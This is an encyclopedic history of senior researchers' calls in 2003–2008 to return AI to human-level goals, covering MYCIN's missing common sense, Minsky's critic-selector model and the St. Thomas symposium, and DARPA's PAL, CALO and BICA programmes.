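# Senior AI researchers' calls to return to human-level AI, 2003–2008

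## How AI moved from general intelligence to specialised programs, 1955–2002

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to make machines do things that require intelligence in people. The researchers who founded it in the 1950s wanted machines with the full range of human mental abilities. By the 1990s most of their successors were writing programs for particular tasks, such as playing chess or recognising speech. Between 2003 and 2008 several founders and leaders of the field, among them Marvin Minsky, John McCarthy and Nils Nilsson, said publicly that the field had abandoned its original goal and should return to it. In the same years AAAI, the main American society for AI research, held meetings on the subject, and DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, funded programmes on systems that reason and learn.

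That first aim is usually called human-level AI, meaning a machine that can do the range of intellectual tasks people do. No such machine was built in the twentieth century, but a hypothetical one could diagnose an infection, tell the family when the patient will be home, and help a child with fractions the next morning. Narrow AI means programs built for one kind of task that cannot be turned to another. Chess is the standard example, and *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on game-playing programs, uses it to contrast narrow AI with human intelligence, which copes with many kinds of problem. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 but could not play draughts.

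### The 1955 proposal

The name "artificial intelligence" comes from *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, a funding proposal dated 31 August 1955. In it, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) proposed a two-month study by ten people at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire the following summer. McCarthy taught mathematics at Dartmouth and Minsky was a junior fellow at Harvard. The other two proposers were Nathaniel Rochester, who managed information research at IBM, and Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories, already famous for the statistical theory of information. The field marked its fiftieth anniversary at Dartmouth in 2006 with a conference, AI@50.

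The 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth summer research project on artificial intelligence was based on the conjecture that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence, including learning, so precisely that a machine could simulate it. John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon wanted to make machines use language, form abstractions and concepts, solve kinds of problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. They thought a well-chosen group could make a significant advance on at least one of these in a summer. They wrote that the computers of the time might be too slow and have too little memory to simulate the higher functions of the brain, but that the major obstacle was that nobody could yet write programs that made full use of them.

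The roboticist Rodney Brooks points out in *The Origins of "Artificial Intelligence"* that this was a bold thing to write when the world had only a handful of digital computers, none with more than a few tens of kilobytes of memory. He also notes that the proposers never defined intelligence or argued about whether a machine could have it. These omissions probably made the later drift towards specialised programs easier. Without a definition, nobody had an agreed way to tell whether a program was a step towards the aim, and a program that did one impressive thing could pass for one.

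Early researchers knew that their programs were small. Many worked in the "blocks world", a table of toy blocks whose positions the programmer typed in, so that the program could plan how to stack them without needing vision. According to Brooks, researchers chose such worlds because they could make progress there on problems that would later matter for human-level intelligence.

Geffner (2018) writes in *Model-free, Model-based, and General Intelligence* that the hand-written programs of the 1960s and 1970s tended to fail on any case the programmer had not foreseen. Researchers blamed missing knowledge, a natural diagnosis, but it was not obvious what to do about it. Some kept presenting their programs as demonstrations of abilities the programs did not really have. Douglas Lenat and his colleagues on the Cyc project set out to write down all everyday knowledge by hand. Another large group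 narrowed the subject their programs covered until a team could write down everything relevant to it.

### What MYCIN could not answer

Expert systems apply hand-written rules from specialists in one subject. MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s that McCarthy criticised in a lecture, advised doctors on blood infections and meningitis. *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1984) describes a typical session, in which the doctor sat at a terminal and answered questions with single words or stock phrases. The questions began with the patient's name, sex and age and went on to suspected organisms, sites of infection, symptoms such as fever, and laboratory results.

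The program used a collection of rules, each with a pattern and an action, to produce both its questions and its conclusions. It compared a rule's pattern with the facts in its database. If they matched, it filled in the rule's variables from those facts and carried out the action; if not, it tried another rule. For example, if the organism stained gram-positive and grew in chains of round cells, a rule might record streptococcus as a likely identity. At the end, the program recommended a course of antibiotics, and the doctor could ask for the reasoning behind it.

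Within its subject, MYCIN scored better than medical students, interns and practising physicians, and about as well as specialists in bacterial disease who worked in the same format.

MYCIN was limited by what its variables could stand for, which was bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments. No variable stood for doctors, hospitals or death. None ranged over patients either, so the program never compared two people's infections. This would have made it hard to modify MYCIN to learn from its cases.

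In *Common Sense Knowledge*, a later part of the same lecture, McCarthy listed questions that anyone in a hospital might ask but MYCIN could not answer, such as when a patient would be ready to go home or what would happen if the patient were given penicillin. MYCIN's rules went directly from facts about an infection to a treatment, without representing what the treatment would do. The doctors who supplied the rules had thought about those effects, but the program did not include their reasoning.

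McCarthy's worst example from the medical program MYCIN was cholera. For a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died of fluid loss long before. According to Nilsson's *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence* (2010), McCarthy is supposed to have entered a male patient who had undergone amniocentesis, a test on pregnant women, and MYCIN accepted him. The story is hearsay, but it fits the program's design, since no specialist had thought to write a rule that men do not get pregnant.

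The rules lacked common sense, the everyday knowledge and reasoning that nearly everyone has and seldom states. McCarthy illustrated this with the glass of water on his podium. Everyone in the room could foresee, without solving the equations of fluid flow, that if he knocked it off, the glass would break within a fraction of a second and the water would splash less than ten feet. In a draft abstract, *What is common sense and what programs need it* (1983), he had described common sense thinking as a way of choosing an action by applying general knowledge of the world to the case at hand, and he held that general intelligence requires it.

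In his lecture, McCarthy doubted that a team could solve the problem simply by adding more rules. He gave the example that two objects often make a noise when they collide. A person can use this fact to make a noise, to avoid making one, to explain a noise, or to explain why there was none. He can also use it to predict that the dog will bark if an intruder steps on the gravel. A MYCIN-style rule contains a fact only as part of a procedure that links one pattern to one action, so each of these uses would need its own rule. On this view, the field needed a way to write a fact down once and use it for purposes nobody had listed in advance.

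People also withdraw conclusions when they learn new facts. If we hear that a machine in an office needs power, most of us assume that it plugs into the wall. If we then learn that it is a mobile robot, we drop that assumption and think of a battery. Logicians call this nonmonotonic reasoning. Ordinary deductive logic does not allow it, because adding facts never makes a valid proof invalid. Nonmonotonic reasoning became a busy research topic in its own right during the 1980s.

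McCarthy granted that MYCIN did reasonably well without common sense as long as the doctor using it had some. The specialists he asked disagreed about whether it was fit for sale. Some thought it needed only a way to be kept up to date with new diseases. Others thought it unusable outside experiments, because it gave no sign when a case fell outside its competence. McCarthy suspected that the second group underestimated doctors. Much of the later argument depends on the point that narrowness does rather little harm when a competent person is always present, but much more when the program has to act alone.

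### Why specialisation paid

Money was one reason for the move to specialised programs. In the early 1980s companies and government agencies expected far more of AI than it could do, which Nilsson blames partly on researchers' exaggerated promises. At AAAI's 1984 convention Drew McDermott of Yale chaired a panel on the "Dark Ages" of AI, where he described deep unease among older researchers and warned of an "AI winter". It came within a few years. DARPA's budget for basic AI and its Strategic Computing programme fell from $47 million in 1987 to $31 million in 1989, according to figures Nilsson takes from the historian Alex Roland. AI companies closed, and AAAI's membership fell until 1996, when it settled between 4,000 and 5,000.

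Although DARPA's total funding shrank, Carnegie Mellon University got more money for work on speech understanding and driverless vehicles. Two increases at one university are weak evidence of a policy, but they fit Nilsson's account. He describes sponsors turning to computing in general for help with specific problems, such as better databases, and researchers learning to be content with adding bits of intelligence to other people's systems. Researchers also made fewer bold predictions, and the stated purpose of their work changed from replacing human effort to assisting it.

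Specialised programs were also easier to test. According to Geffner, researchers turned in the 1980s from programs for ill-defined problems to algorithms for exact mathematical tasks. One such task is satisfiability, which means finding out whether any assignment of true and false to a logical formula's variables makes the whole formula true. The known methods can take time that grows exponentially with the number of variables, so a better solver is one that can handle bigger formulas in a reasonable time. Researchers could compare solvers by running them on the same problems. They held competitions, which had no equivalent for common sense, and these produced hundreds of benchmark problems and showed which promising ideas actually worked.

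Some of these programs were general in their own way. A satisfiability solver accepts any problem that someone can state as a formula of the right form, whereas MYCIN handled only infections. But the person who writes the formula still has to do the part of the work that requires understanding the situation.

Mathematics from other fields also helped. Nilsson describes the technical work of these years as deeper than before, strengthened by new connections with statistics and control engineering, and thinks it answered some of the criticism of earlier systems. Statistical methods suited the benchmarks of the period because a program that estimates its answers from data can naturally be scored by how often it is right on new examples.

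Success of this kind split the field. The founding conference of 1956 had ten participants, according to American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence*. Brooks recalls that so much new work was soon appearing that nobody could follow all of AI. Groups with a common set of problems set up their own journals and conferences, where the reviewers knew the history of those problems. He estimates that there were at least twenty or thirty such groups. Computer vision, one of the largest, had half a dozen major journals and at least four major conferences a year. Brooks co-founded one of the journals in 1987, and it had published 2,080 articles by the time he wrote his essay in 2018. A young researcher could spend a whole career in that literature without having to ask how vision connects with language or planning.

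Some researchers kept trying to put the parts together. In 1996 Doyle and colleagues listed ten research areas in AI, and one of them, cognitive modelling, included building integrated architectures that reproduce features of human cognition. These are usually called cognitive architectures, fixed designs of memories, processes and control meant to support many mental abilities in one system. The standard example is Soar, which Allen Newell began with two of his students in the early 1980s. Its rules have patterns and actions, much as MYCIN's did, but every task uses the same working memory and decision procedure, and only the knowledge changes. Integrated system is a broader term for any system that joins abilities usually studied separately. An early one was Shakey, a mobile robot that Nilsson and his colleagues at the SRI laboratory worked on from the late 1960s, which combined routines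 for vision, route-finding and planning.

Brooks does not accept that the field ever gave up its aim. He writes that all AI researchers were ultimately interested in full human intelligence, however narrow their results looked, and that the goal was simply very hard. His account deserves some weight as evidence of their motives, since he was there and belonged to two of the breakaway groups himself. But it is little evidence of what they worked on, because a researcher could hope for human-level AI all his life and still publish only on narrow problems such as edge detection.

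### Nilsson's "Eye on the Prize"

The complaint of 2003–2008 was already familiar in the 1990s. In *Eye on the Prize*, Nilsson (1995) told the same story as Geffner, but closer to the events. He wrote that AI had set out to write programs with the general problem-solving abilities of humans, but the emphasis had moved to "performance programs", whose competence was highly specialised. McCarthy went further in the abstract of a Stanford lecture, *From Where AI Is Now to Human-Level AI* (1998), writing that many had redefined AI in ways that ruled out the original goal.

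Nilsson expected general programs to use the specialised ones as tools, much as people do. *Tool Use for Autonomous Agents* (2005) quotes a passage from his article in which he says that an intelligent program must be able to find out which knowledge and tools suit a problem, and to learn how to use them. Under this plan, a more general program would consult MYCIN about a cholera patient's infection, work out for itself that he also needs fluids, and tell the family when to expect him home.

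This proposal would make thirty years of narrow work useful to the larger aim. But choosing the right tool, and noticing when its answer makes no sense, takes the common sense that MYCIN's rules left out, and more tools do not supply it. Nilsson wrote that building the tools was important, but that work on the tools alone had not brought the field any closer to its original goal.

Even so, he believed in 1995 that AI was beginning another transition, one that would revive the effort to build programs with general, humanlike competence. Ten years later he was still arguing for that revival.

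## Minsky's complaint that AI had abandoned common sense, 2002–2008

Minsky was ruder than Nilsson, who had put his complaint politely, as advice about what to do next. In a speech at Boston University in the spring of 2003, Minsky said that "AI has been brain-dead since the 1970s". Davies, who called Minsky his hero, took the remark as an insult to everyone in the field in *AI is not brain dead, but perhaps it's mentally handicapped*. He explained that Minsky thought researchers had stopped trying to reach general human-level intelligence, and that Minsky's main example was commonsense reasoning.

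Techdirt's news item *Minsky Blasts Modern AI Research* (May 2003) reported that the researchers Minsky criticized felt a bit insulted, though nobody seemed very surprised. It suggested that if he was unhappy with other people's work, he should do the work himself. Minsky was already doing so. A year earlier he had met with about twenty researchers to plan a machine with common sense, and he was writing a book, *The Emotion Machine* (2006), on how such a machine might think.

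### One method per group

Minsky's notes for a talk in April 2008, *2001 is Past, but where is Hal?*, take their title from the talking computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, on which he had been a technical consultant. Minsky (2008) wrote that progress was rapid until around 1980, but that most researchers then settled on a single approach and the field split into specialties. He named eight specialties and a weakness of each.

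| Method | How it works | What Minsky thought was wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | A program tries actions and repeats those that bring a reward | Needs better credit assignment |
| Rule-based systems | Programmers write if–then rules, as in MYCIN | Do not scale up well |
| Neural networks | Simple linked units learn by changing the strengths of their links | Do not support reflective thought |
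| Statistical methods | A program estimates probabilities from data | Do not support good abstractions |
| Formal logic | A program derives conclusions from exact statements | Too rigid to exploit analogies |
| Genetic programs | A program makes variants of other programs and keeps the best | Cannot represent "negative" knowledge |
| Baby machines | A system starts with very little and learns from experience, like an infant | Never developed high cognitive levels |
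| Insect-like robots | A robot reacts directly to its sensors, with little or no planning | Never developed high cognitive levels |

Credit assignment means working out which of many earlier choices deserves credit for a success. A program that learns a game only from whether it won, lost or drew gets very little information from each game. Minsky wanted the credit to go to the strategy that had divided the goal into subgoals. He also conjectured that people learn far more by understanding why an attempt failed. Negative knowledge is knowing which actions to avoid because they would make matters worse.

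Minsky had the most to say about baby machines, which were meant to learn from scratch. In *PART VI. COMMON SENSE*, a draft chapter of *The Emotion Machine*, Minsky (2005) wrote that several projects had tried to build one, and that each made progress at first and then stopped extending itself. He suspected that they stalled because none of them found good new ways to represent knowledge. He objected only to starting from scratch, not to learning itself, and offered the difficulty of teaching a kitten calculus as evidence that human babies are born with intricate ways to learn.

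Minsky's 2008 list gives judgments without experiments, but he had some experience behind it. From 1965 he and his students at MIT worked on a robot that could build arches and towers from children's blocks. Minsky (2005) writes in *PART V. LEVELS OF MENTAL ACTIVITIES*, another chapter of the draft, that the first version made hundreds of kinds of mistakes, such as trying to put a block on top of itself. It also had trouble finding edges, because two neighbouring surfaces could look almost identical. The group tried a dozen ways of finding edges, none of which worked well alone, and got better results by combining them.

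Even the combined methods made too many mistakes when information flowed only from the camera image to the description of the scene, because later stages could not correct earlier ones. The researchers therefore let information flow in the other direction too. After tentatively identifying a rectangular block, the program could search for its missing edges. One program could then often identify the blocks in a scene from the silhouette alone. This is decent evidence that one vision task needed several methods, but much weaker evidence for Minsky's conclusion that a whole mind does.

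Minsky also wrote that people in AI conceal the limitations of their methods to keep their investors, whereas in physics finding a theory's deficiencies can win a Nobel Prize. His only example was the denial of the limits of non-recursive neural networks, and he named no one. The charge does not fit the solver competitions, where anyone could see which programs failed, but there were no such contests for common sense.

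Minsky had made a milder form of this complaint at AI@50 in July 2006. He said that too many people in AI did what was popular and published only their successes, and that the field could never be a science until it also published its failures. He wanted a few bright researchers to pursue their own ideas instead of their advisers', and regretted that so many students went into business or law.

On 16 July he spoke again at the AAAI Fellows' Symposium, a meeting of the society's elected fellows held directly afterwards. The record is a set of brief notes by Chao and Aggarwal (2006), in *AAAI Fellows' Symposium*, so his exact words are uncertain. According to the notes, he was disappointed in AI after 1980, asked why students work on popular things, and complained about people who chased good results for reporters. He wanted more work on reasoning, commonsense knowledge and, perhaps surprisingly,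 neural networks.

The programs Minsky praised that day were old ones, including Daniel Bobrow's, which solved algebra word problems. He also recalled Eugene Charniak's analysis of a children's story, which appears in Minsky's draft chapter on common sense. Mary, invited to Jack's party, wonders whether he would like a kite. She shakes her piggy bank and it makes no sound. Readers understand without being told that Mary wants to buy a birthday present and has no money. People seldom write such things down because everyone knows them, so Minsky doubted that a program could acquire common sense by searching the Web. Charniak had since moved to statistical methods, which he defended at AI@50.

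Universal Machine agreed with Minsky about fashion in AI research. *AI has been brain-dead since the 1970s* (2012) describes a year when RoboCup, a robot football competition, was held alongside IJCAI, the main international AI conference, and more people registered for RoboCup than for the conference.

### The St. Thomas symposium

Minsky's alternative took shape at a two-day symposium on the island of St. Thomas in April 2002. He ran it with Push Singh, his doctoral student at MIT, and Aaron Sloman, a philosopher and AI researcher at the University of Birmingham. Other participants included Lenat of the Cyc project and the novelist Vernor Vinge.

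Minsky opened by proposing to choose a method for each problem according to how many causes are at work and how much each contributes. To tell whether a patch of an image shows skin or cloud, a program has to add up small clues from a great many pixels, and statistical methods do this well. Checking that a computer program is correct is the opposite sort of problem, since changing one bit can change everything the program does, and formal logic suits it. Problems with a moderate number of causes of modest influence fall in between. Minsky put much social reasoning in this group and thought that reasoning from analogies and past cases would work best there.

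Minsky, Singh and Sloman admitted that methods kept working on problems outside the places this scheme gave them. Statistical programs, for instance, had replaced rule-based ones for parsing sentences. They reasonably treated the scheme as a first draft. But a statistician could have concluded from parsing that statistical methods were spreading to more problems and might continue to do so.

Singh then proposed testing an architecture in a simulated version of the old blocks world, with realistic physics and, more importantly, several simulated people. The proposal set off a heated debate. Lenat thought the world had too few objects and suggested a house or office like those in the computer game *The Sims*. Others wanted to start from a useful product, such as a search engine, and add common sense over time. Ben Kuipers of the University of Texas worried that somebody would then find a few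 tricks that made the product work adequately, and general progress would stop. He thought most previous projects had gone that way. In the end the participants largely agreed to start with the simple world.

They also needed a way to measure progress, so after the meeting Sloman wrote a series of scenes of increasing difficulty. In the easiest, a person climbs a ladder, takes a box from a high shelf and climbs down. In a harder scene, somebody asks the climber why he is on the ladder. The system should understand why "To get the box" is a sensible answer, while "To increase my height above the floor" is correct but useless. Later the person has to build the ladder, finds that the rungs fit loosely, refuses to climb it and explains the danger. In the last scene he sees someone else about to climb it, and has to know that the other person could get hurt and would not like it. Each scene tests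 both the action and the ability to talk about it, so a program could not pass by memorising movements.

Researchers also disagreed about how much such a system would need to know. Cyc held over a million facts and rules by then, and Lenat thought adult common sense might take 100 million. Minsky estimated a few dozen million, supposing that a person knows perhaps a million things in each important area of life, and that it is easy to think of a dozen such areas but hard to think of a hundred. Roger Schank, known for his work on how people understand stories, objected that Cyc's logical axioms were wrong for making analogies. Minsky wanted to attach more to each fact, such as the problems it could help solve and the known arguments against using it.

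The participants agreed that no single technique would be enough, and that neither a huge store of facts nor a baby machine was likely to succeed without an architecture to make use of it. The architecture had to include many kinds of representation, several methods of inference, several ways of learning, and a way to decide when to switch from one to another.

### Critics, selectors and levels of thinking

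Minsky's design for this is the critic-selector model, which deals with what decides which parts of the mind should be at work. The general idea goes back to his older theory of the mind as a society of small parts, which, according to *Examining the Society of Mind*, began in conversations with his MIT colleague Seymour Papert in the early 1970s.

*Computing commonsense* (Singh, Minsky and Eslick, 2004) models a mind as a very large collection of resources, each roughly the size of a rule, a small network of facts or a subroutine. Only some are active at any moment, and the active set makes up one "way to think". This set hardly changes while things go well. When the mind gets stuck, a critic, a resource that recognises one type of obstacle, activates a selector, which switches on a different set.

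Minsky (2005), in *PART VII. Thinking*, gives simple examples of ways to approach a problem. If it seems familiar, one can reason by analogy with an earlier problem. If it seems unfamiliar, one can describe it differently. If it is still too difficult, one can divide it into parts, and if it is too complex, one can replace it with a simpler one. If nothing else works, one can ask another person for help.

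When several critics respond at once, the system needs a policy for choosing among them. It could follow the critic with the highest priority, the one most strongly aroused, or the one that gives the most specific advice. Minsky expected simple policies like these to fail in complicated situations, so he added critics that watch other critics. If too many critics respond, the system should describe the problem in more detail, and if too few respond, it should describe the problem more abstractly. After a run of failures, it should switch to another set of critics.

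The model also covers learning. People who finally solve a hard problem tend to remember the answer. Minsky thought it was often more useful for them to ask what had kept them from finding it sooner, then make a new critic for that type of problem and connect it to the strategy that worked.

He arranged all this in six levels, which he illustrated with Joan, a woman crossing a street to deliver a report. She hears a sound and instinctively turns her head. She sees a car coming fast, and her alarm is partly a learned reaction. She then deliberates, comparing what would happen if she went on or went back, and runs across. Afterwards she reflects that she had worried too much about being late and had forgotten her injured knee when she made the decision. She also tells herself that it was reckless, which Minsky calls self-reflection because she is judging herself as well as the decision. At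 the top level, self-conscious thinking, she wonders what her friends would have thought of her.

Deliberation is the level where common sense saves the most work. If a plan takes 20 steps and each step offers two choices, there are about a million possible paths. If the planner searches forward from the start and backward from the goal, the two searches can meet after ten steps each, and each covers only about a thousand paths. This assumes that the backward search also has only two branches at each step, which Minsky admitted is not always so. Guessing a good halfway point, and then further points between, cuts the search again. Minsky argued that good guesses of this kind come from everyday knowledge.

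Participants at St. Thomas asked whether all six of Minsky's levels were necessary, or whether one reflective level would be enough. In Minsky's draft, an imaginary psychologist complains that the levels blur into one another, and a philosopher adds that no theory should have more parts than it needs. Minsky accepted that the boundaries were indistinct. But he thought that the search for the simplest theory, though it had worked well in physics, had held psychology back, and that a theory known to be incomplete should leave room to grow. This is reasonable advice for someone collecting ideas, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because almost any behaviour will fit somewhere among six blurred levels and an open list of critics.

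### Two children and some blocks

Minsky's favourite illustration was two children playing with blocks. He pointed out that a child thinks about much more than stacking. Some questions are physical, such as what would happen if he pulled out the bottom block. Others are social, such as whether to help the other child with his tower or knock it down, and how the other child would feel about that. The child may also wonder whether the arch-shaped block is within reach, where he left it, and whether the long flat one is behind the stack.

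No single representation works well for every kind of common-sense reasoning. A planner that has the position of every block can predict which one will fall, but not whether a child playing with them will cry.

Singh and colleagues worked through the scene in detail with two simulated robots, Blue and Pink. Blue wants a tower three blocks high and has stacked two. It sees a blue block, doubts that it can reach it, and tries, but its arm is fully extended and its hand is still empty. A critic detects that the method has completely failed, and a search for another way to reach the block finds nothing. A selector then switches Blue to social thinking. Pink is nearby and close enough to reach the block. Pink might want the block for itself, but it has just remarked that Blue is building a tower, so it understands Blue's goal, and helping would take very little effort. Blue says that it cannot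 reach the blue block and points.

Blue's change of approach would be slow if the social resources had to start from nothing. Minsky's answer was the "panalogy", short for parallel analogy, which links different representations of one situation so that a change in one updates the others. In another example from *Computing commonsense*, a robot plans a route that passes close to a second robot, Robbie. The route planner registers only a position, but the link passes it to a set of social rules, one of which connects being near a talkative robot with a likely delay. A critic can then send the planner back to look for a better path.

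### How well the case stands up

Singh, Minsky and Eslick wrote the exchange between Blue and Pink, including Blue's thoughts, by hand as a storyboard to show what the architecture would have to do. In October 2004 they were still developing the program and building the simulated world. They expected the finished system to have perhaps millions of resources, but many of its critics existed only as English sentences.

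Singh did more than anyone to turn the ideas into software. He had started Open Mind Common Sense, a website where the public entered everyday facts, and his doctoral work implemented parts of the critic-selector model. In spring 2007, Minsky (2007, *The Society of Mind*) asked students in his MIT course to describe critics and selectors that had helped them with the problem set itself, and referred them to Singh's thesis for ideas. Neither the thesis nor the course amounted to a working system at scale, so nobody could tell whether the critics would cooperate or keep interrupting one another.

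Singh and colleagues expected a different objection, that a design made of so many lists and catalogues was inelegant. They replied that an ordinary computer needs thousands of small programs and files to operate, and that nobody should expect a mind to reduce to a simple algorithm. This view differed from that of people who hoped one general learning method would produce most of a mind's abilities.

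The "brain-dead" remark was also unfair to a lot of good research. Davies pointed to the years of work that let a credit card company's computer understand a customer's voice over the telephone, and to progress in perception, which Minsky overlooked by emphasizing high-level reasoning. Progress in robotics was also strong evidence against the remark. In 2005 a driverless car won a 132-mile race across the Mojave Desert.

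Davies still agreed with Minsky about the neglect, but attributed it less to cowardice or greed than to the nature of the work. Research on human-level intelligence is hard to fund and hard to turn into testable hypotheses, and it requires combining other people's systems, which colleagues regard as inferior work. Two veterans of the field were still making a similar complaint in 2021. In *Toward a New Science of Common Sense*, Brachman and Levesque (2021) wrote that common sense had rarely been central to AI, and they blamed the field's frequent focus on expertise.

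Mind Hacks' *Minsky slams modern AI* raised the problem that the standard for intelligence keeps changing. In the 1960s people said that chess required intelligence, and when computers began to win they said that it did not. This is a good reply to some critics but a poor one to Minsky, who had been asking since the 1960s for programs that understand children's stories and play sensibly with blocks. In 2005 he was still waiting for a machine that could read a book, clean a house or baby-sit. In his 2008 notes he added that no program could tell a dog from a cat, a task that neural networks did well by the mid-2010s.

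The success of statistical methods was harder to answer. Minsky replied that numerical links are opaque to high-level reasoning. Someone who sees only the number 12 cannot tell whether it came from 5 plus 7 or 27 minus 15, or whether it counts eggs or years. A neural network likewise stores what it has learned as numbers, the strengths of its links. It might recognise an apple, Minsky argued, but no other part of the system could use those numbers to find out where apples grow. He preferred semantic networks, in which each link has a label such as "supports" or "part of". They also cope better with facts that involve three things, such as Charles giving Joan a book.

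Minsky did not want to abandon numerical methods. His earlier essay *Logical vs. Analogical* criticised purely logical systems because they cannot represent the uncertain and approximate connections that people use to form new hypotheses. He wanted each kind of system to make up for the other's defects. But he predicted that neural networks and statistical systems would never become very clever until someone gave them higher, reflective levels. That prediction has failed, since neural networks trained on text can now explain why Mary's silent piggy bank matters without having been given labelled links or a catalogue of critics. His point about opacity has held up better, because researchers still cannot explain in detail how such networks arrive at most of their answers.

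## DARPA's cognitive systems programmes, 2002–2008

While Singh was still writing storyboards for Blue and Pink, DARPA's Information Processing Technology Office (IPTO), which funded a good deal of AI research, was paying hundreds of researchers to build software that combined reasoning with learning. Ron Brachman, a specialist in how computers represent knowledge, directed the office from 2002 to 2005 and was also president of AAAI from 2003 to 2005.

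An earlier IPTO (1962–1985) had sponsored work that led to personal computers and the internet. Its first director, J.C.R. Licklider, hoped that people and computers would work as close partners. Brachman and his deputy, Zachary Lemnios, wanted to revive that hope. In *DARPA's New Cognitive Systems Vision*, an article for computing researchers, Brachman and Lemnios (2002) set out what they wanted to fund and asked for ideas.

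### What IPTO meant by a cognitive system

Brachman and Lemnios argued mainly that computer systems had become too hard to maintain. Because processors and memory were cheap, engineers had built systems that hardly anyone could understand or repair, and every added part gave intruders another way in. The two men thought computers should do some of the work of looking after themselves.

A cognitive system, in their sense, learns from its own experience and from advice. It can explain what it is doing and why, and get itself out of "mental blind alleys". When something goes wrong, it works out the cause and watches for the same trouble in future. People without special training can set it up and run it. In a speech the same year, *Systems That Know What They're Doing*, Brachman (2002) said the aim was for computers to reason, learn, and respond intelligently to things they had never encountered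 before.

That is close to McCarthy's complaint about MYCIN, whose rules failed on cases its specialists had not thought of. But the definition was loose. A computer network that repaired itself after an attack would satisfy much of it and still be far from human-level AI.

IPTO also had a rough design in mind. *DARPA's Impact on AI* (Brachman, Gunning and Burke, 2020) reproduces the office's internal diagram, which has three layers of processing. Reactive processes respond automatically to what the sensors detect. Deliberative processes plan, diagnose and imagine what would happen next. Reflective processes observe the system's own reasoning and behaviour. This design roughly merges the bottom two of Minsky's six levels into one and the top three into another, so IPTO sided with the people at St. Thomas who thought one reflective level might be enough. The diagram has no box for learning,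 because the office wanted every part to learn.

Brachman and Lemnios knew that many of these goals were old, but they gave three reasons for trying again: computers would soon match the computing power of animal brains and perhaps human ones, neuroscience had produced new models of how the brain works, and AI programs had succeeded in practical jobs such as controlling spacecraft. They admitted that no single reason was decisive. They imagined a long agenda, from software that could help debug itself to "truly intelligent" systems of many components, but the office would begin with assistants for individual people.

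The sums were large for AI research. In February 2005, the Department of Defense's *Cognitive Computing Systems* (2005), a budget paper for Congress, requested $200.8 million for the coming fiscal year and planned $241.0 million for 2007. *Cognitive Computing Systems* (2007) put the 2007 figure at $180.0 million, after Congress had cut $41.2 million from a request that was already lower than the plan. The budget also covered work that is not AI in the usual sense, such as radios that choose their own frequencies and software that recovers from attacks.

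### The assistant that learns

The flagship programme was the Personalized Assistant that Learns (PAL), which DARPA launched in 2003. Its manager, David Gunning, explained the need for it in a speech at DARPA's 2004 conference. He complained that pop-up computer helpers rarely offered what the user needed and that automated telephone lines broke down outside their script. He compared using one to talking to "an idiot savant from Mars". He blamed these failures on the systems' inability to reason or learn.

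DARPA wanted software that could do the work of an executive assistant. It would handle email, make appointments, prepare its user for meetings, work out what the user was doing, and suggest the next step. In the military version the user would be a commander, and the assistant would take over the administrative work of a command post.

Two large teams built prototypes, CALO (Cognitive Agent that Learns and Organizes) and RADAR. The research institute SRI International led CALO. Carnegie Mellon University started RADAR, and SRI later took over its leadership. Adam Cheyer, CALO's chief architect, counts more than 400 researchers from more than 25 universities on CALO alone. A DARPA chart lists over 100 university researchers and students and over 20 institutions for all of PAL, so the two counts probably cover different groups. The budget line that paid for PAL received about $159 million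 in fiscal years 2004 to 2007, but in the early years it also paid for a separate programme on command systems.

Each team worked in three tiers. University groups did basic research on learning, reasoning, perception and dialogue. A second group selected the best results, modified them and combined them into one assistant. A third adapted the assistant for military commanders.

CALO contained many separate learners. One predicted how urgent a message was, another predicted whom the user would want to copy in, and others grouped messages and files by project. The user could teach CALO a task by demonstrating it or explaining it in a dialogue. In meetings, CALO processed speech and handwriting and tried to recognise the topic and whether people had agreed. It was supposed to ask the user when it was unsure of a conclusion, and the 2005 budget plans included a component that would do this whenever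 CALO's confidence fell below a set threshold.

With so many learners, the difficulty was keeping their conclusions consistent. The email learner might infer that Ann works on the budget, while the meeting learner infers that she has left the project. If both store their conclusions, the meeting scheduler cannot determine whether to invite her. DARPA had seen a worse case of this in the 1980s with the Pilot's Associate, a planned assistant for fighter pilots. Lockheed's engineers had carefully checked that its five expert systems could exchange data. But when the systems ran together, each pursued its own strategy and the pilot got conflicting advice.

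Much of the basic research in PAL therefore tried to combine logic with probability. In ordinary logic, a single exception makes a general rule false. One method, the Markov logic network, gives each rule a numerical weight, so a situation that breaks the rule becomes less probable instead of impossible. For example, a system can keep the rule that people copied in on a project's messages work on that project, even if someone's manager is occasionally copied in too. Minsky had listed formal logic and statistics as rival specialties, each with its own weakness, and this work was a serious attempt to join them.

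DARPA tested the assistants every year, and a team that failed could lose its funding. According to Brachman, Gunning and Burke, the tests measured how much the whole system improved after a week of learning. This was a sensible measure because programmers could not pass simply by putting more knowledge in beforehand. But a system that started badly could show a large gain and still be a poor assistant, and a gain in office work did not show that the system could learn anything else. The three, two of whom had managed the work at DARPA, concede that the tests were often frustrating and sometimes counterproductive, but say they also led to new insights.

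### From CALO to Siri

Cheyer and some other members of the project used CALO every day and kept revising it, but the full system was too heavy to distribute widely. The team therefore made lighter versions, including CALO Express for Microsoft Office users and Active Ontologies, a toolkit that let developers connect AI components by dragging and dropping them.

As DARPA's funding wound down, SRI put its own money into an iPhone assistant and set up a company, Siri, Inc., to sell it. The company built its technology on Active Ontologies. A few weeks after Siri appeared as a free app, Steve Jobs called the founders and persuaded them to sell the company to Apple, which later built Siri into the iPhone 4S.

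Cheyer writes that such assistants would not exist without DARPA. He has reason to credit his sponsor generously, but Siri clearly descends from PAL, since the same people carried the same software from one project to the other. It is much less clear that Siri inherited what made PAL ambitious. Siri was built on the kit for joining components. CALO's many learners were meant to let an assistant improve through months of work with one person, but most were too elaborate for a phone. Brachman, Gunning and Burke write that the programme's capabilities went well beyond Siri's.

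### BICA's designs for a mind

Gunning also managed Biologically-Inspired Cognitive Architectures (BICA), which relied on new knowledge of the brain, IPTO's second reason for trying again. The programme's first phase began in October 2005 and paid only for designs. DARPA planned to choose teams afterwards to build and test complete models of human cognition within four or five years.

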